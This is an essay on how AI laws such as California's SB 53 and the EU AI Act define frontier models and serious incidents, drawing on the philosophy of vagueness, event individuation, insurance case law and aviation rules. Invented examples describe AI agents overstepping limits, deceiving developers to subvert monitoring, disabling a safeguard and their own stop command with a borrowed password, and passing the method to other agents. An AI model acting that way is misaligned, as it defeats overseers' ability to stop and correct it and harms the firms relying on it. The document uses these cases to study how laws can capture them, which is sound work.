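# Defining serious AI incidents and frontier models in law

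## What a legal trigger does and why vague terms cause trouble

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence place most of their duties on a few companies. A company that builds the most capable models may have to publish a safety plan, assess the dangers of a new model before release, or tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. Each duty applies only when its trigger, a condition set out in the law, is met.

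Much of the argument over these laws concerns two triggers, "frontier model" and "serious incident". Loosely, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a serious incident is an event grave enough that the authorities should know about it. Engineers and officials can usefully discuss both without agreeing on where the terms stop applying. But a company lawyer needs to know, because she has to decide whether the law covers a particular model or event, usually by a deadline.

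### The parts of a trigger

For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires certain developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company has to settle five things to know whether and when it must report.

A legal trigger must first define who is covered. Under California's SB 53, the duty to report incidents falls on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The statute defines that loose term exactly, as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Legislators use it as a measurable proxy for dangerous capability. Some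 duties in SB 53 bind only a "large" frontier developer, whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, but the duty to report incidents binds smaller ones too.

Then something has to happen. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or bodily injury;
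- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of listed kinds;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

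The words "single incident" already assume that people can count incidents, which turns out to be harder than it looks.

The duty to report also depends on what the developer knows, because it runs from "discovering" the incident, a word missing from the statute's list of definitions. Suppose an engineer notices an odd log entry on Monday, the security team works out on Friday that a model produced it, and the legal department concludes two weeks later that the episode meets the definition. Any of those days could arguably count as the day of discovery. The choice matters because the developer has 15 days from discovery to report. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

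When it is unclear whether an event qualifies as an incident, the developer decides first. The state's reporting form must include the reasons why the incident qualifies, so the developer has to classify the event before anyone outside the company sees it. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review reports from members of the public. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties, and a court would make the final decision. But a developer that concludes, whether in good faith or out of self-interest, that an event doesn't qualify doesn't file a report. The authorities then depend on an outsider or a whistleblower to learn that the event might have qualified.

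The European Union's AI Act arranges the same parts differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. They must report as soon as they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The deployer's awareness can therefore start the provider's deadline. Causation is another source of doubt, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance treats an indirect link as sufficient.

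SB 53 contains both a frontier-model trigger and an incident trigger. The frontier-model trigger identifies a model or company in advance, so a developer can work out whether it will be covered before it starts a training run, and can plan for that or stay below the threshold. The incident trigger identifies an event after it has happened, when the evidence is incomplete and the people who hold it may prefer not to report. The incident trigger applies only to developers who meet the frontier-model trigger, so a mistake in the frontier-model trigger also affects which incidents must be reported. For example, if a developer has never trained or begun to train a model beyond 9 × 10^25 operations and its model causes a death, SB 53 does not require it to report.

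### Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

The standard illustration of unclear law comes from H.L.A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into the park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart described a core of settled meaning with a penumbra around it. A term is vague when it has borderline cases, where competent users of the word who know all the facts can still disagree about whether it applies. Roller skates are a borderline case of "vehicle", and measuring them more carefully would not settle the question.

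Real courts faced the same problem in *Garner v Burr* (1951), a British case about whether a chicken coop was a "vehicle". The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*. The law made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres, and Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his coop and towed it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed their decision because Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage roads whatever they carry. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" means, but they disagreed about what Parliament had done by using the word, and in particular about how far to pursue the law's purpose when a criminal conviction was at stake. Endicott points out that a court might decide differently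 about the same coop under a tax on vehicles.

Vagueness also produces an old logical puzzle, the sorites or paradox of the heap. In Endicott's version, a new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber cannot make a tyre bald. Applying the second premise repeatedly leads to the conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald, so nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres. The conclusion is absurd, yet no one can point to the molecule that made the difference. "Loss of control" raises the same problem. An AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) may ignore an instruction for one second before a human stops it, or for a day. The developer loses control somewhere between those two durations, but no particular second marks the change.

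Ambiguity differs from vagueness in that an ambiguous expression has two or more distinct readings, and the reader has to pick one. SB 53, for example, refers to "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" model weights. Grammatically, "unauthorized" might govern all three nouns or only "access". The first reading is surely intended, and a drafter could remove the doubt by repeating "unauthorized". Repeating a word would not make a vague term like "bald" precise.

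People also call a statement vague when it merely gives too little detail. In *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, Soames (2010) describes a benefits officer who asked whether his children were young enough for his insurance. He answered that both were over 21, and she called the answer too vague, since some children qualify up to their 26th birthday. "Over 21" has an exact cutoff, but it covers too many ages to settle whether his children qualified. Philosophers call this generality, and much of the dispute over whether vague laws do any good depends on distinguishing it from vagueness.

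A term has open texture when it may fail to settle a case nobody foresaw, even if it has caused no trouble so far. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea, and Hart brought it into legal theory. Someone writing a park rule in 1961, for example, would not have considered delivery robots. Careful drafting can remove ambiguity and reduce vagueness, but it cannot deal with facts that do not exist yet. This is probably the hardest of these problems to solve in a law on a fast-moving technology.

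The First Amendment Encyclopedia gives three reasons why the US Supreme Court has held overly vague statutes invalid: people get no fair warning of what the law forbids, officials can enforce it arbitrarily, and speakers avoid conduct that is in fact lawful. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, finds that most of the statutes the Court has struck down for vagueness make people conform either to facts they cannot know or to norms they cannot ascertain. According to FindLaw's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*, a driver charged with failing to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" manner argued that the statute was unconstitutionally vague. Montana's Supreme Court agreed with him in 1998 insofar as the statute governed speed.

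Vague reporting laws can also fail to give fair warning, although a duty to file a report is less serious than a criminal conviction and nothing here implies that AI reporting laws are void. Hart held that in at least some borderline cases the law gives no answer, so the judge has discretion to choose one. Ronald Dworkin, his best-known critic, argued that there is virtually always a right answer. If Hart is correct, a company in a borderline case may learn from a court, long after the 15-day deadline, that it had a duty to report that the law had not settled at the time.

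### Rules fixed in advance and standards applied afterwards

One response is to replace the vague term with a number. Lawyers discuss this as the choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the usual starting point, distinguishes the two by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, while a standard gets it afterwards, as when a court decides that a driver's speed was unreasonable on a wet night.

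A rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because somebody has to study the problem and choose the number. It usually costs less to use, because under a standard each person who acts, and each official who judges them, has to work out what the standard requires. Let F be the extra cost of drafting the rule, s the cost of applying the standard to one case, r the cost of applying the rule to one case, and n the number of cases. The rule is cheaper overall when n(s − r) is greater than F.

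Suppose drafting the rule takes 2,000 extra hours of work, and a case takes 50 hours under the standard and 10 under the rule. The rule breaks even at 50 cases. It saves 18,000 hours over 500 cases but adds 1,800 over five. The cases also have to be alike. If they fall into ten kinds, each needing its own rule, drafting takes about ten times as long and each rule covers a tenth of the cases. Rules therefore save work where cases are frequent and similar, as in traffic or tax.

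Kaplow argues that precise rules are more worthwhile when they will apply to many cases. If serious AI incidents are rare, this reasoning seems to favor a standard for the incident trigger. Frontier developers are also few, so the number of cases gives only weak support to a numerical trigger for models. A numerical trigger gets better support from Kaplow's further point that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. A developer can estimate its training compute before paying for it, but has no similar way to predict whether a court will later call its model dangerous.

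Kaplow assumes that people subject to the law are calculating agents. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, drops the presumption that people always respond as rational choice theory predicts, and argues that this makes the comparison between rules and standards richer. Kaplow's 1992 article and his *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) both distinguish how finely a law sorts conduct from when that detail is supplied. A legislature can enact a crude rule, and a regulator or court can build up a very detailed body of answers after the fact. A statute that is vague when it passes can therefore become more precise over the next ten years if enough cases arise to clarify it.

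### What a sharp line gets wrong

A numerical threshold removes most borderline cases but introduces another kind of error. Suppose a legislature wants reports of every event in which an AI system acts outside what its developer or user authorised and can stop. It considers that phrase too vague to enforce, so it uses property damage as a proxy. The table shows which of ten invented events a company would have to report under cut-offs of $1 million and $10 million.

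| Event | Damage | Does the purpose need a report? | Reported at $1m? | Reported at $10m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent leaves its test environment; an engineer happens to notice | $0 | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Chatbot promises refunds in error | $0.1m | No | No | No |
| 3. Model outage halts a shop's orders | $0.4m | No | No | No |
| 4. Agent deletes a hospital's backups against instructions | $2m | Yes | Yes | No |
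| 5. Pricing model undercharges customers | $3m | No | Yes | No |
| 6. Agent uses stolen passwords on another firm's servers | $6m | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Faulty forecast spoils warehouse stock | $8m | No | Yes | No |
| 8. Agent launches a cyberattack nobody ordered | $20m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Trading model loses money within its authorised limits | $50m | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Agent disables a power company's controls | $300m | Yes | Yes | Yes |

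The purpose requires five reports. The lower cut-off produces seven, so it is over-inclusive by three (events 5, 7 and 9) and under-inclusive by one (event 1). The higher cut-off produces three reports, one of them useless, and misses events 1, 4 and 6. Each cut-off misclassifies four of the ten events. Which is better depends on how bad it is to read a useless report compared with never hearing about the stolen passwords, and better drafting can't settle that.

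Event 1 is a near miss, meaning it could have caused the harm but did not. A damage cut-off would include it only if set at zero, which would also include the other nine events. Damage is a poor proxy here because it measures how an event turned out, and the legislature wanted to know what the system did.

Legislators know that the thresholds they set can miss models that pose serious risks. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the state's Department of Technology may offer the Legislature guidance on redefining which companies the law covers, but the thresholds do not change until the Legislature acts.

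### Whether vagueness is worth having

Some philosophers, including Endicott, think legislators should often keep vague terms. His Oxford thesis (1997) argued that vagueness cannot be eliminated from law, and his book *Vagueness in Law* (2000) extends the claim beyond legal language to law's other resources. He has also argued that vagueness can be useful. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of highway law, which needs a rule against careless driving as well as speed limits, because people drive badly in too many ways for any single measurement to cover. A precise line can also be arbitrary, and a vague standard can leave the decision to someone better placed to make it.

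In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, Waldron (2011) argues that people can follow a legal instruction to be reasonable. His example is a "reasonable speed" statute that an Ohio court considered in 1917. A driver under that statute has to look at the road, the weather and the traffic and judge how fast to go. Waldron claims that this is guidance, because the law directs the driver's own reasoning, and that it respects her capacity for agency as much as a numerical limit does. The argument seems strongest where the person under the duty knows more than the legislator and wants to get it right. An AI developer certainly knows more about its models than a legislature does. Whether it wants to report is less certain, and a vague standard leaves a reluctant company more room to avoid reporting than a number would.

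Roy Sorensen rejects this whole defence in *Vagueness has no function in law* (2001). He holds that borderline cases have true answers that nobody can know, so a judge who rules that the chicken coop is a vehicle, when it is truly borderline, asserts something she is in no position to believe. *May Judges Sometimes Lie?* (2007), which discusses his view, reports that he equates such rulings with lying. Sorensen also denies that delegation justifies vagueness. It makes sense to pass a question to a judge who can find out the answer, but in a true borderline case she can find out no more than the legislator could. On this view, the benefits that people credit to vagueness come from generality. "Careless driving" is useful because it covers texting, tailgating and bald tyres in two words, and its unclear boundary adds nothing to that usefulness.

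Hrafn Asgeirsson and David Lanius both published replies in 2013, Asgeirsson's on the point about delegation. Endicott's side could answer that a court's job includes settling disputes as well as discovering facts. Somebody has to decide whether Burr pays the fine, and it may as well be a body that has heard the evidence and must give reasons. That seems right, but it is a better defense of having a judge than of having a vague statute.

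Sorensen's distinction is useful to a drafter even if his theory of truth is wrong. In SB 53's clause on deception, "deceptive techniques" is general, so the legislature can avoid writing a list of tricks that would be out of date within months. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is vague, because no one can say how large an increase is material. A drafter could keep the first phrase and replace the second with a number if anyone knew how to measure the risk, but the number would misclassify some events, as both cut-offs did in the table.

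## How philosophers and courts decide what counts as one event

A numerical threshold works only if people agree on what to measure. Suppose a law requires a report of any incident that causes at least $1 million in damage, and an AI system causes ten losses of $200,000 each. The company must report the losses if they count as one $2 million incident, but not if they count as ten separate incidents. The same question arises under SB 53, which uses the words "single incident." Philosophers call the problem of deciding where one event ends and another begins "event individuation." Insurers have fought over it in court for decades, because many policies pay up to a fixed limit for each event.

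### What kind of thing an incident is

A drafter first has to decide what kind of thing the law is about, and can choose from the kinds identified in ontology, the study of what kinds of things there are. The drafter can then use conceptual analysis to test a proposed definition by looking for counterexamples. These are cases that meet the definition but plainly aren't examples of the thing, or examples that the definition misses.

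An object such as a server is wholly present at every moment it exists, while an event such as an outage has a first hour and a last hour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002), philosophers commonly hold that objects have fairly sharp edges in space and vague ones in time, and that events have vague edges in space and fairly sharp ones in time. Many events that interest regulators don't have sharp edges in time. A cyberattack might begin with the decision to attack, the first probe of the network or the first stolen password, and nobody can tell from a log file which of these is the true beginning.

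A well-known classification, which goes back to Gilbert Ryle and Zeno Vendler, separates activities, accomplishments, achievements and states. For an AI agent, searching a network is an activity, which has no natural end point. Copying a database is an accomplishment, which takes time and is complete only at the end. Getting into the network is an achievement, which happens at an instant. Having access afterwards is a state, and it makes no sense to ask how long a state took to complete. So "unauthorised access" could mean getting in, which takes a moment, or having access, which can last for months.

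"Process" is a less settled term. Some philosophers use it for anything that takes time to happen, and others for something wholly present at each moment while it goes on, such as a person's walking. The practical difficulty for drafters is that a leak that is still going on has no final total to compare with a threshold.

A disposition is a tendency that a thing has even when nothing brings it out. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if it never breaks. A model's dangerous capabilities are dispositions, since a model that would help someone build a weapon if asked has that capability before anyone asks. Frontier-model triggers are aimed at such dispositions, while incident triggers are normally aimed at events.

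Risk is not plainly an event either. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) compares the official definitions. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so it is a kind of quantity. The international standard ISO 31073 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. Neither definition gives a risk a start time. A company can be exposed to a risk for a year without any incident, and the OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

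"Loss of control" is harder to classify. "Loss" suggests a moment, but people also use the phrase for the state that follows, in which the system is acting and nobody can stop it. Control is more like a disposition, because a developer controls an agent if the agent would stop when told to, whether or not anyone tells it. An agent could disable its stop command on Monday and keep doing useful work, with no sign of trouble until someone tries to stop it on Thursday. If a statute doesn't define the phrase, the company has to decide which day counts as the loss of control.

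It is also unclear whether an omission counts as an event. If Anita fails to turn off the gas and the house explodes, people would name her failure as the cause. Some philosophers accept such "negative events" as real. Others say that "Anita's failure to turn off the gas" describes something ordinary she did instead, such as going out with the gas on. Anyone who accepts negative events has to explain why Anita's omission caused the explosion and her neighbour's did not, since he didn't turn off the gas either. A drafter can avoid this problem by counting an omission only when the person had a duty to act.

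### Three tests for whether two events are the same

Once the law is clearly about events, someone has to count them. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether two descriptions refer to the same event.

In 1969, Donald Davidson proposed that two events are the same if and only if they have the same causes and the same effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* explains why this test is circular. To check whether two events have the same effects, you need to know whether an effect of one is the same event as an effect of the other, which is the kind of question the test was supposed to answer. Davidson accepted the objection, and by 1985 he had adopted the test that W.V. Quine also favoured, on which events are the same if and only if they occupy the same place at the same time.

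Jaegwon Kim treated an event as an object x having a property P at a time t, which he wrote as [x, P, t]. On this account, [x, P, t] and [y, Q, t′] are the same event if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′, so changing the object, the property or the time gives a different event.

The table applies the tests to three examples from the philosophical literature and one invented example about computers.

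| What happens | Davidson (1969) | Quine, and Davidson later | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A metal ball rotates and warms up during the same minute | 2 events | 1 | 2 |
| Brutus stabs Caesar and so kills him | 1 | 1, if the killing ends with the stabbing | 2 |
| Sebastian strolls, and his stroll is leisurely | 1 | 1 | 2, one included in the other |
| A scheduled backup and an agent's theft of the same files run on one processor at the same time | 2 | 1 | 2 |

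Each test has an awkward result. The place-and-time test counts the backup and the theft as one event, which no regulator would want. It also can't separate the ball's rotation from its warming, even in smaller regions of space, because the molecules that jiggle as the ball warms are the same ones that revolve. Kim's test counts the stabbing and the killing as two events, though most people think there was only one.

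In his reply to Kim, Jonathan Bennett says he thinks Kim confused events with facts. If a man assaults a woman by kicking her, the kick is the assault, so there is one event. But there are two facts: he kicked her, and he assaulted her. This distinction is useful for reading statutes, because one act by an AI agent can satisfy two clauses of a reporting law when each clause describes a different fact about the act. The law should specify whether the company then files one report or two.

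Kim wanted Sebastian's leisurely stroll to be a separate event that includes the stroll, as a table includes its top. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the comparison fails because no part of the leisurely stroll is missing from the stroll. Kim's fallback was to treat leisureliness as a feature of one stroll. The same question arises in law if a hospital's AI system fails on Monday and the failure first harms a patient on Thursday. A serious incident began on Monday if seriousness is a feature of the incident, but it may have begun on Thursday if a "serious incident" is a separate event. A deadline that runs from the start of the incident would then differ by three days.

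Criminal lawyers also argue about what counts as one act. The legal philosopher Michael S. Moore holds that every complex act is identical to a bodily movement, so moving a finger, firing a gun and killing someone can be one act. Goldman, in *Action and Crime*, admires much of Moore's theory but rejects this claim.

All these tests are for deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same event, not when several events make up a larger one. A war, for example, can count as one event even though its battles are separate events. Whether losses reach a threshold usually depends on this second question, about parts and wholes. Bennett and others doubt that metaphysics can settle even the first question, because which events a sentence refers to depends heavily on context. The outcome of the largest insurance dispute on the subject was largely consistent with their view.

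### The World Trade Center insurance case

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew one airliner into each tower of the World Trade Center and destroyed both. That spring, Silverstein Properties had won the bidding for a 99-year lease on the site from its owner, the Port Authority, which required the company to buy insurance. Silverstein's broker, Willis, arranged about $3.5 billion of cover "per occurrence" from about two dozen insurers. Everyone agreed that the loss was far greater than $3.5 billion. Silverstein could recover up to $3.5 billion if the attack was one occurrence and up to $7 billion if it was two.

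Only one insurer, Allianz, had issued a final policy. The others had issued binders, which are short temporary contracts. The binders didn't define "occurrence", so the courts had to work out what each insurer had agreed to. Willis had sent many of the insurers a draft policy called the WilProp form. The form counted all losses as one occurrence if they were "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes", according to the 2003 appeal decision in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*.

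Willis had written that definition to help its client. A policyholder pays a deductible for each occurrence, so it usually gains when related losses count as one, as Judge Walker explained in *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC* (2006). Under a policy with a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit for each occurrence, two related fires that each cost $3 million bring the policyholder $5 million if they count as one occurrence and $4 million if they count as two. But if each fire costs $12 million, the policyholder receives $10 million for one occurrence and $20 million for two. The losses of 11 September were like those in the second example, so a definition meant to favour the policyholder favoured the insurers.

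One insurer, SR International, sued in October 2001 for a ruling that there had been a single loss, and Silverstein asked for a ruling that there had been more than one. The trial judge held that three insurers, Hartford, St. Paul and Royal, had used the WilProp form, and that under its definition the attack was one occurrence as a matter of law. The appeal court agreed in September 2003. Those three insurers carried only $112 million of the cover, about 3%, according to *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003). Travelers had submitted its own form, which didn't define "occurrence". Silverstein argued that there had been two occurrences under the word's ordinary meaning in New York law. The court answered that New York law had no uniform meaning for the word, and that a jury should hear evidence of what the parties had intended.

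A new trial judge, Michael Mukasey, split the remaining dispute into two phases. In the first, twelve insurers and twenty Lloyd's syndicates argued that they had agreed to the WilProp form. The jury agreed for nine of the insurers and all twenty syndicates, so these owed for only one occurrence. The second phase covered the three insurers that had lost and six more that admitted the form didn't apply to them. In December 2004, the jury found that all nine had agreed to coverage that treated the attack as two occurrences. Bagli (2004) reported that this entitled Silverstein to up to $2.2 billion from them, twice their normal limit.

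The appeal court upheld both verdicts in October 2006. Claims Journal (2006) put Silverstein's total entitlement at about $4.6 billion. This fits the verdicts because it equals about $3.5 billion for one occurrence plus another $1.1 billion from the nine insurers that had to pay twice.

The same morning was one occurrence for some insurers and two for others without contradiction, because the juries were deciding what people had agreed to over the summer of 2001. Moore treated the dispute as a problem of event identity in *The Destruction of the World Trade Center and the Law on Event-identity* (2004), and Metapsychology's *Agency and Action* quotes his hope that the paper would illustrate philosophy's "potential help" to law. That help seems real but limited. A philosopher could have told Willis that "one series of similar causes" was a rule for combining events, but whether Hartford had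 accepted that rule depended on its negotiations with Willis.

When a contract doesn't specify what counts as one event, courts apply general tests. Murray (2009), in *The Law of Describing Accidents*, sorts these into causation theories, which base the count on what produced the harm, and effect theories, which base it on the harm itself. Most courts use some form of causation, but Murray finds that they reach inconsistent results on strikingly similar facts. In 2015, a federal appeals court applied New York's "unfortunate event" test to a chain of road accidents that began when a dump box on a truck hit an overpass and came off. The accidents were related and close together, but the court counted three separate accidents, according to Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015).

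Murray would count losses as separate only if they are statistically independent, meaning that one loss doesn't change the probability of the other. Insurers can predict their total losses because most of their customers' misfortunes are independent, so he thinks the definition should rest on the same assumption. His test seems to make the two aircraft strikes one occurrence, since a single plot made both likely. It would also combine failures at a hundred firms that run the same flawed AI model. That suits an insurer worried about losing money on all of them at once, but a regulator may have other reasons for counting. The test also needs loss data, and a new type of AI failure has little or none.

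### Formal ontologies

Computer scientists do similar work when they build formal ontologies. A formal ontology is a set of defined categories and relations that software can process, so that databases from different organisations can use terms in the same way.

Two widely used general ontologies start with the distinctions above. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) divides everything into continuants, which persist through time, and occurrents, which unfold in it. A server is a continuant, and an outage is an occurrent in which the server participates. A disposition is a continuant that depends on the thing that has it, and a process can realise it. The Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO) similarly separates enduring things from events. In UFO, events are manifestations of dispositions and change one situation into another. Either ontology would separate a model's dangerous capability from an incident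 in which that capability is manifested.

The AI Risk Ontology, AIRO, is narrower. Golpayegani and colleagues built it from the AI Act and ISO standards, with 56 classes and 61 relations, and added a vocabulary of 402 terms that are more specific. Its participants include the provider, the deployer, the user and the "AI subject", the person the system affects. It describes harm as a chain in which a risk source gives rise to a risk, the risk has a consequence, and the consequence has an impact on people, society or the environment. A risk control can act at any point in the chain. Separating consequence from impact is useful because ISO's standards focus on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act is mainly about harm to people.

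AIRO's key risk concepts don't include events. ISO defines a consequence as the outcome of an event, but Golpayegani and colleagues replaced "event" with "risk", which they define as a state of uncertainty. Their change works for a document that lists what might go wrong, but less well for a report of what did go wrong, because a driver can lose his job through an event such as a failed identity check, not through a state of uncertainty.

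In one of the cases Golpayegani and colleagues modelled, Uber used facial recognition to verify its drivers' identities, and a driver lost his contract and licences after two failures in a row. A public catalogue of AI incidents has one entry for this system. Golpayegani and colleagues call the entry an incident, but also write that multiple incidents were reported about the system's failure to recognise drivers. Both uses are natural English, but they would lead to different results under a statute with a threshold.

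The AIRO ontology passed software checks for internal contradictions, but a consistent definition can still catch the wrong cases. Golpayegani and colleagues tested AIRO on only three examples, one of them invented. They limited it to AI systems because the AI Act has a different risk process for general-purpose models, so AIRO doesn't cover the duties that apply to frontier models as such.

### A drafting procedure, applied to a three-week failure

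A drafter can turn these tools into questions to ask in order, illustrated here with an invented case. A developer sells an AI agent that manages companies' stored data and keeps costs down. On day 1 it installs a flawed update at three clients.

- On day 2, at a retailer, the agent deletes order records that it had permission to delete but was supposed to keep. The loss is $0.4 million, and the retailer complains to the developer on day 3.
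- On day 6, at a laboratory, a safeguard blocks the agent. It uses an administrator's password to switch off both the safeguard and its own stop command, and deletes test results worth $2 million.
- On day 9, the laboratory's agent saves a note about its method in a library that the developer's agents share.
- On day 12, the agent at a shipping company reads the note, does the same, and deletes delivery schedules. The loss is $3 million.
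- On day 15, a factory that has never used the agent runs out of parts because the shipping company can't deliver them. It loses $5 million.
- On day 19, the developer tries to stop the agents and finds that it can't. Engineers cut off their access on day 21.

The first step is to decide what kind of thing the trigger refers to. "Loss of control" could mean the moment on day 6 when an agent disabled its stop command, the state that lasted until day 21, or the failed attempt on day 19. "An agent disables a control without authorisation" is clearer because it describes an event with a date.

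Next, the drafter has to identify the participants, specifying whose acts matter, whose losses count and who must report. Three copies of one model were running here, so the drafter should specify whether they are one agent or three, and whether harm to the factory counts even though it has no contract with the developer.

The drafter then sets the start and end of an event and a rule for combining events. All three philosophical tests treat the deletions at the retailer, the laboratory and the shipping company as different events, so the tests don't help to combine them. The table shows four possible rules and a reporting threshold of $6 million.

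| Rule for counting | Incidents | Loss in each | Reports at $6m |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the flawed update that lies behind them all | 1 | $10.4m | 1 |
| By chain of acts, following the note from the laboratory to the shipping company | 2 | $0.4m; $10m | 1 |
| By each agent's deletions and the losses they caused | 3 | $0.4m; $2m; $8m | 1 |
| By firm harmed | 4 | $0.4m; $2m; $3m; $5m | 0 |

The first three rules each produce one report, but the reports differ. Under the third rule, the developer wouldn't have to mention the laboratory, where an agent first switched off a safeguard.

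The rule also affects the deadline. Suppose the developer must report within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the whole episode is one incident, the retailer's complaint on day 3 arguably counts as discovery, and the report is due on day 18, a day before the developer finds out that it can't stop its agents. If the laboratory's case is separate and the developer learns of it on day 19, it has until day 34. A drafter who prefers a broad count should therefore say whether learning of one part starts the 15 days, and should require the developer to update its report.

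A simple test for the causal link is whether the loss would have happened without the agent's act. The factory's loss passes, but by the same test, the laboratory's careless storage of a password was also a cause of the laboratory's own loss. The drafter could limit the link to losses that a developer could reasonably expect, but that would add another vague term.

The severity scale comes next. Financial losses are easy to add up, but they capture little of the harm to a patient whose treatment was delayed because the laboratory lost her results. A scale could count delayed treatment separately, or it could make disabling a safeguard reportable at any level of loss.

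Finally, the drafter lists clear and borderline cases and tests the wording on them. The law should clearly cover the laboratory case and clearly exclude an agent that deletes a file at its owner's request. The retailer's case is borderline because the agent had permission for the act but used it in a way that nobody wanted. The wording "disables a control without authorisation" excludes the retailer's loss. If the drafter thinks the law should cover that loss, she has to go back and change the kind of event.

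### What the procedure leaves open

The legislature has to choose the regulator's aim before it can choose a counting rule, because none of these steps shows which row of the table is right. A regulator has reason to count by update if it wants to find dangerous updates, or by firm if it wants to help injured firms.

Treating several losses as one incident doesn't always favour the same side, as Silverstein's broker found. A damage threshold works like a deductible, and a maximum penalty for each incident works like a policy limit. A developer would therefore prefer the losses it causes to count separately when deciding whether it must report them, and together when a court sets the penalty. A legislature could use a different count for each purpose.

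The developer may also never learn whether the retailer's agent and the laboratory's agent went wrong for the same reason. It could not then apply a rule that counts events by underlying cause, however carefully the legislature had worded it.

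## From accident rules in other industries to the first definitions of an AI incident

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and computer networks wrote incident triggers long before anyone proposed one for AI. Some triggers depend on facts that the person filing the report can check, such as whether a passenger broke a bone. Others require a judgement about how close a harmless event came to disaster. The people who first defined an AI incident borrowed from both kinds.

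### Aircraft accidents and near-accidents

The US federal regulation *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR, 1988) defines an aircraft accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The event must happen between the time anyone boards the aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has left it. An injury is serious if, for example, it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, beginning within seven days of the injury, or if it breaks a bone, apart from simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose.

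A safety officer can apply these tests from a hospital record without deciding what "serious" means. The definition also avoids much of the counting problem, because a flight has a beginning and an end. For drones, the period runs from switching the system on for a flight to switching it off at the end of the mission. A law could set the start and end of an AI agent's work in the same way if someone starts the agent for one task and then shuts it down, but this wouldn't help much with an agent that runs for months.

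Events that harm nobody are harder to define. The US rules call an occurrence other than an accident an "incident" if it "affects or could affect the safety of operations", which could include almost anything that goes wrong on a flight. But operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board only of accidents and of events on a fixed list, which includes an in-flight fire, the loss of information from more than half of certain cockpit displays, and damage of more than $25,000 to other people's property. They must also file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but they have to file one for a listed incident only if the Board requests it.

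The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, uses a vaguer test in Annex 13 to its founding convention. A "serious incident" involves circumstances indicating "a high probability of an accident". The difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result", according to an ICAO note that Godley (2020) quotes. Desjardin's *Identification of serious incidents* gives the example of an Airbus A321 that took off in snow, rolled up to 90 degrees to the left and varied in altitude between 5,000 and 14,000 feet. The crew regained control and diverted to another airport.

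Few cases are that clear. ICAO publishes 20 examples of events that may be serious incidents, but some states used them as a checklist, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022). Examples can also be vague, such as controlled flight into terrain "only marginally avoided", which is on the European Union's list in *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010).

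In July 2020 ICAO added two questions for investigators to consider in order: could the event credibly have become an accident, and were the remaining defences effective or limited? The event is a serious incident if an accident was credible and the defences were limited. If two aircraft are on a collision course but both have automatic collision warnings and both crews follow them, the defences were probably effective. If the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other before air traffic control notices, the defences were limited. An engine failure in a single-engine aircraft can be a serious incident over a city but an ordinary incident over an airfield.

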